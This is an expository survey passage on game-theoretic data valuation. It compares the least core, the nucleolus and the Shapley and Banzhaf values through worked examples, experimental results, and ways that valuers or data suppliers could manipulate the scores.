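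The nucleolus is harder still to estimate from samples. Yan and Procaccia study how to find a payoff that gives most coalitions nearly the same excess as the nucleolus does. They prove that any deterministic method that does this for all games and sampling distributions needs a number of coalitions at least proportional to 2^(n/3), or roughly 10²⁰ for 200 examples. Because this is a worst-case result, they also tested small games with 10 to 14 input features. A small fraction of the coalitions was enough to find a payoff that met nearly all the least-core constraints, but even a sizable fraction gave a poor approximation of the nucleolus.

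Other methods choose constraints more selectively. *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (2026) repeatedly proposes a payoff, samples coalitions to look for one that it underpays, and adds that coalition's constraint. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of samples grows as n²/δ instead of n/δ², which is better only when n is below 1/δ. With 1,000 examples, δ would have to be under 0.1 per cent. The method also approximates the egalitarian choice by running the search once for the smallest e and once for the smallest sum of squares. Li and colleagues use a single program that minimises e plus a tiny multiple of the sum of squares, and prove that the result converges to the egalitarian payoff as the multiple shrinks to 0.

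### Computing without a linear program

Gemp, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling*, avoid the linear program. Their simplest method fixes e and starts from an equal division. It takes one coalition at a time, and if that coalition's excess is above e, it divides the shortfall equally among the members. It then moves to the nearest payoff with the right total and no negative scores.

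In Game A with e = 6, the scores start at (8, 8, 8). Examples 1 and 2 must together get 24 but have 16, so each gains 4. The scores then sum to 32, and subtracting 8/3 from each restores the total and leaves (9.3, 9.3, 5.3). Repeating both steps gives (10.2, 10.2, 3.6). Example 3 loses a third of its score each time, and the scores approach (12, 12, 0).

It is impossible to go through every coalition in a large game, so a second version uses random batches. Its expected shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/T^(1/4) after T steps, so halving it takes 16 times as many steps. A third version, the Core Lagrangian, also searches for the smallest e. Gemp and colleagues compared it with Yan and Procaccia's linear program on 2,500 random voting games with 100 players. In the same running time, the Core Lagrangian usually found payoffs with a smaller largest excess, although the linear program sometimes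 did better when a motion needed about half of the total weight to pass.

In these games, finding a coalition's worth only requires adding its members' votes. With training data, it requires training a model for each coalition, so saving time on the linear program matters much less. The ban on negative scores is a more serious limitation. In the six-player game, it would raise the distractors' scores from −10 to at least 0, and the useful players' total score would then be at least 50 points below their worth as a coalition, instead of 30.

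### Scores as an additive approximation

Li and colleagues give a way to compare the least core with the semivalues. A list of scores defines an additive game, in which a coalition is worth a constant b plus the sum of its members' scores. In an additive game, the best order is to add players from the highest score to the lowest. Ranking players by score therefore amounts to replacing the real game with an additive one and solving that. The least core and the semivalues use different criteria for a good approximation.

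Every semivalue can be obtained by fitting additive scores to the coalitions' worths by least squares, using some set of weights that depend only on coalition size, and then shifting every player's score by the same amount. In Game A, an equally weighted fit to the six coalitions other than the empty and grand ones gives b = −2 and scores of 15, 15 and 6. The fit is off by 1 or 2 points for each of these coalitions. Subtracting 4 from each score gives the Shapley values, and subtracting 3 gives the Banzhaf values.

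The least core looks at the worst error. Its constraints appear to limit only underpayment, but because the scores sum to v(N), overpaying a coalition means underpaying everyone else. The total paid to a coalition S must therefore lie between

v(S) − e and v(N) − v(N without S) + e

The total score of S is at most e below what S is worth alone and at most e above what S adds to all the others. In Game A, example 3 is worth 6 alone and adds −6 to all the others, and its score of 0 is halfway between these amounts.

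The entropic least core connects the two approaches. When η is very large, minimising its objective is the same as minimising the sum of the squared excesses, which gives the Banzhaf values with an equal amount added to each to make them sum to v(N). As η decreases, the scores gradually depend less on the typical coalition and more on the coalitions with the largest excesses.

### Rules that drop both linearity and efficiency

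In the least core, b is fixed at the worth of the empty coalition and efficiency fixes the total. Li and colleagues remove both restrictions to get a closer fit. For a number p greater than 1, their p-norm rule chooses b and the scores to minimise

the sum, over all coalitions S, of |v(S) − b − (the sum of the scores in S)|ᵖ

A larger p gives more weight to the largest errors. The ∞-norm rule minimises only the largest error and breaks ties by choosing the smallest sum of squares. All these rules satisfy symmetry, monotonicity and the dummy player axiom. With three or more players, only the rule with p = 2 is linear, and it is the Banzhaf value.

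The case p = 1 fails the dummy player axiom. Li and colleagues give a game with v(1) = 3, v(2) = 2 and v(12) = 1, in which the rule gives both players 0. If a third player joins and adds 1 to every coalition, the rule gives that player 0 as well, though the axiom requires 1.

| Rule | Game A | Game B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf value (2-norm) | 12, 12, 3 | 6, 0, 6 | 18, 12, 9 |
| ∞-norm | 12, 12, 0 | 6, 0, 6 | 18, 12, 12 |
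| Egalitarian least core | 12, 12, 0 | 6, 0, 6 | 18, 9, 9 |
| Nucleolus | 12, 12, 0 | 6, 0, 6 | 19.5, 9, 7.5 |

The three nonlinear rules give the same scores for each game separately, but not for the sum of the games. For the sum, the ∞-norm scores add up to 42, although the grand coalition is worth 36.

Li and colleagues included these rules in the feature-ranking tests on 12 datasets described earlier. A p-norm rule with p other than 2 gave the best rankings on eight datasets, the egalitarian least core on two, and the best of ten Beta Shapley variants on two.

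This count favours the p-norm rules because five of them competed, so a comparison between single rules is fairer. The 5-norm rule did better than the Banzhaf value on 11 of the 12 datasets, though by less than 2 per cent on seven of these. Its largest lead was on a dataset of printed letters, with a summed model output of 2.48 against 1.85. The egalitarian least core did better than the Banzhaf value on only five datasets, and the ∞-norm rule did so on only four. So the improvement came from giving large errors more weight than least squares does, not from considering only the worst case.

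On the six datasets with more than 30 features, Li and colleagues computed the semivalues exactly, but the nonlinear rules had to use 1,000 sampled coalitions per feature, so the comparison may understate how well the nonlinear rules perform. For training data, the semivalues could easily do better. The worths in these tests contained no training noise, and a rule that gives extra weight to the largest errors will also give extra weight to a coalition whose model happened to train badly.

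## How well the least core values data in experiments

Researchers have compared the least core with the Shapley value on training data since 2021. The least core has been clearly better at one task, which is picking out the most useful examples in a synthetic dataset. On photographs, the two differed in accuracy by half a percentage point or less, and the Shapley value has been much better at finding mislabeled emails. The least core also does well in games where some players do harm only when grouped with good players, but it can lose that advantage when the scores are computed from a sample of the coalitions. These tests use the egalitarian least core unless another version is named.

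### Removing the best and worst examples

The usual test of a data score is to remove examples in order of score and retrain the model after each step. If the score is good, accuracy falls quickly when the highest-scoring examples are removed first and stays high when the lowest-scoring ones are removed first.

Yan and Procaccia ran both versions, removing 5 per cent of the examples at a time. One dataset had 200 synthetic examples with 50 features each. The other had 600 photographs of dogs and fish, which a pretrained network had converted into lists of features. They trained logistic regression models on both, with limits of 5,000 to 50,000 trained models for each set of scores. On the synthetic data, the least core did significantly better than leave-one-out scores, random scores and two estimates of the Shapley value. On the photographs, it did slightly better than the stronger Shapley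 estimate, which averages over random orders of arrival and cuts an order short once further examples barely change accuracy.

These budgets are small for the Shapley value. Evaluating one complete order of 200 examples requires training 200 models, so 10,000 models allow about 50 orders, or somewhat more with the shortcut. Yan and Procaccia report that this estimate needed 2.17 million models to converge on the synthetic data. The least core's linear program extracts more information from each model because every constraint involves the scores of all the members of a coalition. The test is therefore relevant to someone with little computing power, but it doesn't show that exact least-core scores would beat exact Shapley values. The Banzhaf value would have been a useful comparison because its estimator also uses every model to score every example, but none of the removal tests described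 here included it.

Yan and Procaccia's results are also harder to interpret because they used raw accuracy as a coalition's worth but set the empty coalition's worth to 0. This baseline error doesn't affect the Shapley value's ranking, but it can change the least core's. In the sum of Games A and B, the least core scores are 18, 9 and 9. Including the 50 points for guessing in each game changes them to 47.3, 47.3 and 41.3, which moves example 2 from joint last to joint first. If the baseline is large enough, the exact least core ranks examples only by what each is worth alone. The effect on the removal tests is hard to judge, because a random sample of coalitions includes few with only one example.

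Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado (2023), in *[Re] If you like Shapley, then you’ll love the core*, repeated the tests ten times with fresh data or splits. On the synthetic data, the least core was again better at finding the best examples, but no method was clearly better at finding the worst. Leave-one-out did about as well as the game-theoretic methods, which made the researchers doubt that this dataset was a good choice.

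On the photographs, the least core led by about 0.5 per cent when the best examples went first, or about three of the 600 test photographs. When the worst went first, the differences were only 0.2 per cent, or about one photograph. With a budget of only 5,000 models, the Shapley value did better than the least core at finding the best examples, although Yan and Procaccia had recommended the least core for small budgets.

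Kera and colleagues ran the removal tests again in 2026, with 20 repetitions on synthetic data and five on the photographs. They averaged accuracy over the removal of the first 35 per cent of the examples. They compared the entropic least core with each of the other two rules, so subtracting one difference from the other gives the egalitarian least core's advantage over the Shapley value, in percentage points:

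| Trained models | Synthetic, best first | Synthetic, worst first | Photographs, best first | Photographs, worst first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2.8 | −0.04 | 0.33 | −0.01 |
| 10,000 | 4.2 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| 25,000 | 3.9 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 50,000 | 2.7 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

An advantage of 3 or 4 points is large enough to matter to someone who wants to know which examples a model depends on most, but it appeared only in the synthetic data. For discarding bad examples, the choice between the two rules made little difference on either dataset. The entropic version improved on the egalitarian one by at most half a point.

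Gemp and colleagues tested other kinds of data, with a budget of 50,000 models and their own algorithm, which doesn't allow negative scores. They removed the highest-scoring examples from a set of 506 Boston house prices and a set of 442 diabetes records. Accuracy fell more when they used the least core's scores than when they used the Shapley value's, so the least core's top examples were the more important ones. In additional tests, which included a small wine dataset, using the Shapley value's scores sometimes lowered accuracy more once they had removed 40 to 50 per cent of the data.

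The Shapley value did better on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models and pick the better one. Gemp and colleagues used 1,000 of these judgements to fit Elo ratings, the kind used to rank chess players, for 20 language models, then tested how well the ratings predicted 10,000 other judgements. With 1,000 examples, the budget allowed only about 50 complete orders of arrival, compared with more than 100 for the house prices. The Shapley value did better here even though its estimate used the fewest orders, so a shortage of samples can't fully explain which rule does better. Gemp and colleagues leave open when to prefer each rule.

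### Noisy examples and wrong labels

Yan and Procaccia also added random noise to part of a dataset and reported that the clean examples' share of the total score rose with the amount of noise. Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado could not reproduce this. When they added noise of up to three times the features' standard deviation to a fifth of the synthetic examples, the clean examples' share stayed about the same. Even at the highest noise level, fewer than half of the noisy examples were in the lowest-scoring fifth under either rule. The two tests may not have been equivalent, because the code they received from Yan and Procaccia also flipped the labels of the noisy examples.

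Yan and Procaccia flipped 20 per cent of the labels on 1,000 emails from the Enron spam collection. Correcting the lowest-scoring emails first worked much better than correcting emails at random, but they didn't compare the least core with the Shapley value on this task. Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado made that comparison, using 5,000 trained models per set of scores, and found that the Shapley value was about 50 per cent better than the least core at detecting flipped labels. They also removed the lowest-scoring emails and retrained. They could not reproduce the least core's good results with accuracy as the utility function. They did reproduce them with two other performance measures, but the Shapley value did as well or better. They suspect that 5,000 constraints were too few for the least core.

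Kera and colleagues found a similar difference with 489 training emails, about 98 of them mislabelled, and the same budget. They checked as many of the lowest-scoring emails as there were flipped labels:

| Score | Share of flipped labels found | Average accuracy while correcting labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 20% | 72.0% |
| Egalitarian least core | 27% | 73.1% |
| Shapley value | 43% | 73.1% |

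This is the largest difference between the two rules on real training data. Someone cleaning a dataset would find about 42 wrong labels instead of 27. But the model's average accuracy was practically the same under both rules as Kera and colleagues corrected the labels of the lowest-scoring 35 per cent of emails.

The least core probably does poorly here because it depends on the coalitions with the largest excesses, which may have little to do with a particular email. A wrong label tends to do a little harm in many different training sets, and an average over coalitions captures this harm.

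Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado conclude that they would use some version of the Shapley value to find outliers and perhaps the least core to find the most valuable examples. They are sceptical about using either for payment. Most scores lie close to 0, only the extremes are clearly different, and a second run can reorder many examples.

### Contextual distractors

The least core should have its greatest advantage with players that help small coalitions but harm the full one. In *Seeing Through Distractions*, Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera call a player a contextual distractor if adding it to all the others lowers their worth by at least some positive amount γ. Such a player has a leave-one-out score of −γ or lower, so example 3 in Game A qualifies with γ = 6. The definition also covers a group of players treated as one.

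The constraints of the least core limit a distractor D to at most its leave-one-out score plus e, where e is the smallest possible value of the largest excess. Therefore, for any semivalue,

semivalue of D − least-core score of D ≥ semivalue of D − leave-one-out score of D − e

In Game A, the right-hand side for example 3 is 2 − (−6) − 6 = 2, which equals the difference between its Shapley value of 2 and its least-core score of 0. The bound holds for every payoff in the least core, so it doesn't depend on the selection rule. But it is uninformative when e is large compared with the harm. In the sum of Games A and B, example 3 has a Shapley value of 8 and a leave-one-out score of 6, and e is 3, so the bound is 8 − 6 − 3 = −1.

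Nagarajan and his co-authors assume that the distractor's average marginal contribution never rises as coalitions grow. The inequality above holds without this assumption, but they need it for a simpler condition. Suppose D adds more than β on average to coalitions of size k. Under the assumption, it also adds more than β to smaller ones, so the semivalue exceeds the least-core score by at least

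(β + γ) × (the semivalue's weight on sizes 0 to k) − e

A semivalue therefore gives a distractor a higher score than the least core does if it puts enough weight on the coalitions that the distractor helps. The bound doesn't establish which score is more useful.

In Kera and colleagues' six-player game, the Shapley value gives each of the two distractors 3, while the egalitarian least core gives each −10. Neither distractor meets the definition above on its own, because removing only one of them lowers the total by 5. Both meet Kera and colleagues' broader definition, which requires harm to only one coalition.

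As a pair, they also meet the narrower definition. If we treat the pair as one player, it adds 10 points in four of its five possible positions in the order of arrival and −50 when it comes last, so its Shapley value is −2. The sign changes from positive to negative under the same rule, so part of the problem is that we scored the two separately. To avoid this, someone would have to suspect the right pair. The least core gives the pair −20 either way, and the bound, −2 + 50 − 30 = 18, is again exact.

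### Distractors in images

The experiments in *Seeing Through Distractions* use parts of an image as players. The worth of a coalition is the classifier's raw score for the correct class when only the parts in the coalition are visible. The classifier stays fixed, so these games have no training noise.

For a controlled test, Nagarajan and his co-authors trained classifiers to recognise cats, dogs and birds after adding a red marker to every dog photograph and 30 per cent of the cat photographs. The marker became a sign of a dog. For each of two networks, they then chose 100 cat photographs in which the marker raised the cat score when there was little other evidence of a cat and lowered it when there was a lot. They divided each photograph into 64 patches. The average scores of the patches that the marker mostly or largely covered were:

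| Network | Least core | Shapley value | Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.22 | 0.42 | 0.36 |

They also scored the whole marker as one player under weighted Banzhaf values, in which every other patch is present with probability t. With ResNet-50, the marker's average score was 0.46 above its least core score at t = 0.2 and 0.03 below it at t = 0.65. With ViT-B/16, the two scores crossed between t = 0.65 and t = 0.8. A linear rule can therefore give the marker about as little credit as the least core does, but the t needed depends on the network.

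Kera and colleagues ran a version of this test on 100 correctly classified cat photographs that contained the marker, without selecting them by the marker's effect. Removing the marker raised the cat score in about three quarters of them. The least core gave the marker a negative total in 76 per cent of these cases, and the Shapley value did so in 38 per cent.

The difference is large, but the experiment counted the marker as harmful if removing it from the complete image raised the cat score. This test uses the marker's leave-one-out score, so leave-one-out would have been right every time, with only two runs of the classifier per photograph. The least core used 6,400 sampled coalitions. It might be more useful when nobody knows which patches to remove together.

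For natural images, Nagarajan and his co-authors used Salient ImageNet, in which people have marked visual features that are not part of the main object. They kept regions that helped the classifier when the surrounding evidence was weak and harmed it when the evidence was strong. This left 354 regions for ResNet-50 and 108 for ViT-B/16. The regions' average totals were 2.34 and 2.18 under the Shapley value, and 1.26 and 1.65 under the least core. In one photograph of a stove, adding the fire to a view that already contained strong evidence lowered the stove score from 9.00 to 7.80. The fire's total was 3.60 under the Shapley value and 0.85 under the least core.

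On 200 other regions per network, chosen at random from those that affected the prediction but did not show the same reversal, the least core gave slightly higher scores than the Shapley value, so the difference does not reflect a general tendency of the least core to give lower scores. But even the least core gave the distractors positive scores on average, and there is no independent measure of how much credit a fire should get for making a stove recognisable. The team also selected the regions with the reversal because the theory requires that pattern, so the results don't show how common such regions are.

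### When the sample misses the harm

The least core can penalise a distractor only if its linear program includes coalitions that reveal the harm. In the artificial games with 10 or 14 players described earlier, sampling coalitions made the least core worse at ranking the distractors last, but it still did better than a Shapley estimate from the same coalitions. With half of the coalitions, for instance, the least core scored 0.97 and the Shapley estimate 0.69, where 1 is perfect.

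The loss was far greater in a harder set of games, where only the coalition of all the useful players and no distractors earned the bonus. With 12 useful players and two distractors, the least core scored 1 when it had every coalition and 0.11, about the lowest possible score, when it had a tenth of them. A distractor added 1.2 points to an ordinary coalition and the average useful player added 1, so without the coalition that earned the bonus, the distractors appeared to be among the best players.

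With 200 training examples, a random sample of 50,000 coalitions has practically no chance of including any particular coalition. Adding the 200 coalitions that leave out exactly one example would help, because every example's score would then be at most its leave-one-out score plus e. But this would not reveal a pair of distractors like those in the six-player game, and in neural networks the training noise could be larger than the harm.

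*In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core*, by Harris, Prasad and Trockman, describes a method that searches more actively for coalitions whose total score is less than their value, but it also draws coalitions at random and could miss a single decisive one. Kera and colleagues left this method and that of Gemp and colleagues out of their comparison because neither allows negative scores.

None of these experiments identified contextual distractors in a real training set. They may be uncommon there, since under the scaling formula of Covert and colleagues an example's average effect never changes sign. Kera and colleagues point out that mislabeled examples are not necessarily distractors, and they leave open which practical tasks would benefit from finding distractors.

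## What the axioms do not settle in data attribution

The axioms restrict how a rule turns a game into scores, but whoever scores the data must still define the game by choosing a learning algorithm, a performance measure and a set of players. Two people who define the game differently can get different Shapley values for the same data without either violating an axiom.

### Choices that change the scores but not the model

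*Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* examines choices that change each example's value without changing the final model.

The axioms do not settle how to treat very small training sets. Ordinary linear regression with 100 variables has no unique solution on fewer than 100 records, yet the Shapley value requires a worth for coalitions that small. An analyst could reasonably switch to another method for them or assign them a worth of zero. OpenDataVal, a software package for data valuation, ignores coalitions of fewer than five records by default.

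Suppose someone scoring Game A decides that one photograph is too little to train on, and sets the worth of each example on its own to 0. The pairs and the full set keep their worths. The Shapley values change from 11, 11 and 2 to 10, 10 and 4, so at $100 a point the third supplier's payment doubles to $400. Leave-one-out scores stay the same because they use only the full set and the pairs.

The axioms also leave open the scale of the performance measure. Mean squared error and its square root always rank two models the same way, but Shapley values computed from them can rank two training examples differently. Suppose the mean squared error is 64 after training on example 1 alone and 81 after training on example 2 alone, and adding example 3 reduces these errors to 25 and 9. With three examples, the Shapley value of example 1 minus that of example 2 is half the sum of two differences. Each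 is the error with example 2 minus the error with example 1, first without example 3 and then with it. For mean squared error, the differences are 17 and −16, so example 1 ranks higher. After taking square roots, they are 1 and −2, so example 2 ranks higher. Leave-one-out uses only the second difference and ranks example 2 higher on both scales.

The third choice is how heavily to penalize false positives. The utility can be a classifier's true positive rate minus a weight times its false positive rate, and the right weight depends on how harmful each kind of error is, which people seldom know or agree on.

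The researchers varied one choice at a time on three classification and two regression tasks, scaling the Shapley values so that the average example had a value of 1. On a credit dataset, they varied the size below which a coalition counts as untrained, up to a tenth of the data. The gap between the highest and lowest values was about 5 for the median example and as much as 15 for some. These extremes were found separately for each example. The examples could not all reach their highest or lowest values at once, because efficiency fixes the total.

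The choice of utility function matters less to someone who only discards bad data, but it still matters. Across all the tests, 2 to 5 per cent of examples could fall inside or outside the lowest-scoring tenth depending on which function was used.

### A valuer with a favourite

A dishonest valuer could try several defensible utility functions and report the one that gives a favoured group the largest payment. This needs little extra computing. For example, the valuer can compare cut-offs for small coalitions by reusing the models already trained and recalculating the averages at each coalition size.

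Linearity makes the weight on false positives even easier to exploit. An example's score is its score for true positives minus the weight times its score for false positives, so two sets of scores give the result for every weight. A group's total is linear in the weight, so the valuer can find the highest and lowest totals by checking only the two ends of the permitted range.

The manipulation is hard to detect because each candidate utility function looks reasonable on its own. Publishing the chosen function afterwards would not reveal that the valuer had tried others first. Suppliers would be better protected if everyone agreed on the algorithm, the test and the treatment of small coalitions before anyone calculated a score. Leave-one-out involves fewer of these choices, but it has the weakness with near-duplicates described earlier.

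### Accuracy against F1

Even an honest valuer may have no reason to prefer one performance measure to another. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* compares the rankings that accuracy and the F1 score produce on eight datasets, using 100 training and 50 test examples from each. The table gives the rank correlations for four of the datasets, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

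| Dataset | Shapley value | Beta(4,1) | Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Titanic | −0.19 | −0.17 | 0.94 |
| Credit | −0.47 | −0.44 | 0.87 |
| Pol | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.40 |

On the credit data, examples that rank high by Shapley value under accuracy tend to rank low under F1. The two measures can conflict when one class is rare. A model that never predicts the rare class may be highly accurate, but its F1 score for that class is 0. An example that causes the model to start predicting that class can therefore raise F1 while lowering accuracy.

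The Banzhaf value gave the most consistent rankings on seven of the eight datasets. To explain this, the researchers plot each training example as a point in a plane, using two scores as coordinates. One score is for the share of test items that the model correctly labels positive, and the other is for the share that it labels positive, correctly or not. Accuracy is a weighted sum of these two shares plus a constant, and F1 can be approximated in the same way, so by linearity each measure corresponds to a direction in the plane. The order of the points along that direction is the ranking. The researchers measure robustness by how far the direction has to turn, on average, before a given number of pairs change places. Robustness is highest when all the points lie on one line.

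Under the Banzhaf value, the two scores nearly agree. If an example's contributions at different coalition sizes are uncorrelated, the agreement between its two scores depends mostly on the sizes with the largest weights. On the Titanic data, the two kinds of contribution agreed best at middle sizes, which the Banzhaf value weights most heavily. On the breast cancer data, they agreed at every size, so the choice of semivalue hardly mattered.

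*Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* found that the Banzhaf value was much steadier than the Shapley value when the treatment of small coalitions changed, but about as unsteady when the scale or the penalty for false alarms changed. A robust ranking isn't necessarily a good one, so the comparison is most useful as a warning. If accuracy and F1 give opposite rankings and nobody can say which measure matters, the scores shouldn't be used to decide which data to keep.

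### Fair payment and good selection

Even when the game is fixed, a fair division of its worth can be a poor guide to choosing data. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* illustrates this with three clients and a test set drawn equally from three sources, A, B and C. In one case, each client has data from a different source and adds a third of the total worth. In the other, clients 1 and 2 have the same data, covering A and B, and client 3 has data from C. Every client's Shapley value is 1/3 in both cases.

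Equal payments are reasonable in both cases. In the second, clients 1 and 2 are interchangeable and share the credit for two thirds of the worth. But a buyer who can afford only two clients may take any pair in the first case and must include client 3 in the second. As with Game A and its altered version, the buyer can't tell from the scores which case applies.

The paper formalizes this as a theorem about someone who sees only the Shapley values and must judge which of two candidate training sets is better. Any method of judging has a lowest probability of being correct over all games in which the first set is at least as good, and another over all games in which the second is better. These two probabilities never add up to more than 1, and a coin toss achieves 1. This is because, with three or more examples, any list of Shapley values is compatible with two games that rank two sets of the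 same size in opposite ways. A similar result holds for the Banzhaf value.

This is a worst case over all possible utility functions, including many that no learning algorithm would produce. The same paper identifies two situations where the Shapley value selects the best data.

- A dataset contains k clean examples and some bad ones, and replacing a bad example with a clean one never lowers a coalition's worth. Then the k examples with the highest Shapley values form the best training set of size k.
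- Each example has a fixed weight, and a coalition's worth is an increasing function of its members' total weight. Then the highest Shapley values give the best training set of every size.

Both results hold because, if replacing example i with example j never lowers a coalition's worth, j's Shapley value is at least as high as i's. The same reasoning works for any semivalue that gives some weight to every coalition size, so neither result is an argument for the Shapley value in particular.

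The first result helps with cleaning data but not with choosing among the clean examples. The second is narrower than it looks, because its condition usually fails for accuracy on a whole test set. In the paper's main illustration, a kernel classifier, each training example votes on a test item with a strength that depends on their similarity. The total vote determines whether the prediction is right, so the condition holds for that one item. Accuracy on a whole test set adds up many such functions, each with different weights for the training examples, and the sum usually doesn't meet the condition. Shapley values can still select the best examples when the condition fails. Game A violates it, because example 3 helps either of the other examples alone but harms the pair, yet the Shapley values identify the best single example and the best pair.

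The experiments fit this account. The researchers trained logistic regression models on subsets chosen by Shapley value and compared them with 50,000 random subsets of each size. On clean data, the chosen subsets performed about as well as the average random subset, and sometimes slightly worse. When many labels were wrong, the chosen subsets came close to the best random subset or beat it. The comparison slightly favors the Shapley value because the researchers measured accuracy on the same validation set they used to compute the scores.

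They also propose a check that needs no further training. Computing Shapley values already produces the worths of thousands of coalitions, so one can test how well an increasing function of each coalition's total weight fits those worths. On variants of a dataset with different shares of wrong labels, selection was good when the fit was close and erratic when it was poor. For clean data, a more promising approach is the 2026 remedy described earlier, which selects examples one at a time and gives near-duplicates less credit.

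### Suppliers who submit copies

Suppliers can also change the game by changing the set of players. Suppose the supplier of example 3 in Game A submits the same photograph again from a second account, and neither copy adds anything when the other is present. The table gives the supplier's total from all accounts.

| Extra copies | Shapley value | Banzhaf value | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | −6 |
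| 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 2.25 | 0 |
| Very many | close to 6 | close to 0 | 0 |

Submitting one copy of example 3 doubles its supplier's payment under the Shapley value. In a random order of arrival, only the first of the identical photographs adds anything. With more copies, that first one tends to arrive earlier, when there are fewer other photographs and example 3 is worth more. With k copies, the supplier's total equals the payment for the single photograph under Beta(k + 1, 1), and it approaches 6, the worth of example 3 alone, as k grows. After one copy, the other two suppliers' scores fall from 11 to 10 each.

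*Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) gives the general theory for games with diminishing returns, in which a player never adds more to a larger coalition than to a smaller one inside it. In these games, copying data never lowers a supplier's total Shapley value. Each further copy adds less than the one before, and the total approaches the value of the supplier's data alone. Under the Banzhaf value, the first copy leaves the total unchanged, and later copies reduce it towards 0.

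Han and colleagues test whether a semivalue resists copying by comparing the weights on a supplier's original contributions before and after copying. The semivalue passes if, for every size p, copying never increases the total weight on coalitions of up to p players. They also construct a "robust Shapley value" by reducing the Shapley weights on small coalitions. In their three-player example, the copying player has average marginal contributions of 3, 2 and 1. One copy raises the player's total Shapley value from 2 to 7/3 but lowers the total robust value from 3/2 to 4/3. The reduced weights no longer sum to 1, so the robust value violates the dummy player axiom as well as efficiency.

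Diminishing returns matter for these results. Leave-one-out resists copying in the games that Han and colleagues study, but in Game A the supplier of the blurred photograph avoids a 6-point penalty by submitting it twice, because removing either copy then makes no difference. In Game B, examples 1 and 3 are useless without each other, so arriving early is a disadvantage, and copying example 3 lowers its supplier's total Shapley value from 6 to 4. On the whole test set the two effects cancel, and that supplier's total stays at 4 points after one copy.

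The Banzhaf value's resistance to copying largely disappears when a buyer has a fixed sum to divide. Suppose two suppliers each have one of the near-identical photographs of the dog, worth 12 points whether the buyer has one or both. Each supplier gets 6 under either value. If the first supplier adds a copy, the Banzhaf value of each photograph falls to 3, so the first supplier still has 6 in total but the second has 3. Rescaling these scores to add up to 12 gives the first supplier 8 and the second 4, the same as under the Shapley value.

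Any rule that satisfies symmetry and efficiency must give each of the three photographs 4 points, because they are interchangeable and there are 12 points to divide among them. The egalitarian least core gives the same result, and dropping linearity does not change it.

### Splitting data between accounts

A supplier can gain without copying any data, by splitting what it has between two accounts. In *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) give an example with two suppliers whose data are worth 1 together and nothing separately, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If the first supplier divides its data between two accounts and all three parts are needed to produce any value, each account gets 1/3 and the first supplier gets 2/3. A rule that pays every account its exact Shapley value therefore cannot guarantee that false names are unprofitable.

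Their remedy changes the players again. Software groups examples that are nearly identical or come from the same recorded source, keeps a representative of each group, and calculates a semivalue with the groups as players. The axioms then hold for the groups instead of for the accounts.

Burnat and Davidson tested this with eight simulated suppliers who had 60 examples each. A supplier who duplicated examples across several accounts received 1.74 times the honest payment under the ordinary Shapley value and 0.96 times with grouping. A supplier who divided different examples among three accounts received about 1.6 times the honest payment with or without grouping. Comparing these examples for similarity can't show that the accounts have one owner, so a market would need to check identities.

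The grouping software also needs a similarity threshold, and the right one depends on the data. A threshold of 0.95 stopped the attack on photographs, but on news articles the attacker still received 1.78 times what it would have earned honestly. If the threshold is too low, the software merges the data of unrelated suppliers. If a merged group's score is then divided equally among accounts, everyone in the group has a new reason to open more accounts.

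In *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) propose a value for groups that removes the gain from what they call shell company attacks, in which a group of data owners splits up to raise its valuation. One simple way to remove the gain is to score each example separately and pay each supplier the sum of its examples' scores, because moving an example to another account doesn't change its score. Copying examples would still increase a supplier's payment, since it adds examples to the game.

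Players can also leave the game, because privacy laws in the European Union and California let people have their data deleted. Scores that met the axioms before a deletion may not meet them afterwards. If the supplier of example 1 withdraws from Game B, examples 2 and 3 become equally useless, but their old Shapley values are 0 and 6. *DeRDaVa* (Tian, Sim and colleagues, 2023) avoids repeated recalculation by accounting for the chance of deletion from the start. Its version of symmetry requires equal scores only for sources that are also equally likely to stay, so a source that will probably withdraw gets a lower score than an otherwise identical one that will probably stay.

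### Preference data for language models

Developers train language models on people's or other models' preferences between answers, and these preferences come from many sources. The method of Tamine and colleagues described earlier makes it practical to value these sources by training one model per source. For nine sources in UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated answers, it needed nine training runs instead of 511. In checks on four small language models, the difference between the reconstructed models and models actually trained on several sources was at most twice the difference between two training runs on the same data.

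The utility in this game is the average rating that a reward model, a separate model trained to rate answers, gives to the answers a language model selects from a fixed list. The empty coalition is the language model before any preference training, so efficiency means that the nine scores add up to the improvement over that starting point. This measures improvement in choosing among given answers, which might not match the improvement in the answers the model writes itself.

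Tamine and colleagues calculated the scores under three reward models. The results were broadly similar, and most of the sources from the FLAN collection scored close to 0. Two other sources, ShareGPT and UltraChat, stood apart under one of the reward models. Because the Shapley value is linear, a developer who wants to weight the reward models differently can combine the existing scores using those weights. How to divide the data into players is less settled. Treating the FLAN sources as one player instead of several could change their combined score, for the same reason that splitting accounts does.

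### Payments to many data owners

A market might have thousands of owners, and in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* Tamine and colleagues ask what happens to one owner's payment as the others multiply. They keep that owner's dataset fixed and draw the other owners at random from a common population. With I owners in all, the Shapley value of owner i is close to

(nᵢ/n̄) × cᵢ × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(I − 1))/I

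where nᵢ is the size of the owner's dataset and n̄ is the average size. The number cᵢ measures how much the utility would rise, per unit of change, if the overall mix of data moved towards owner i's mix.

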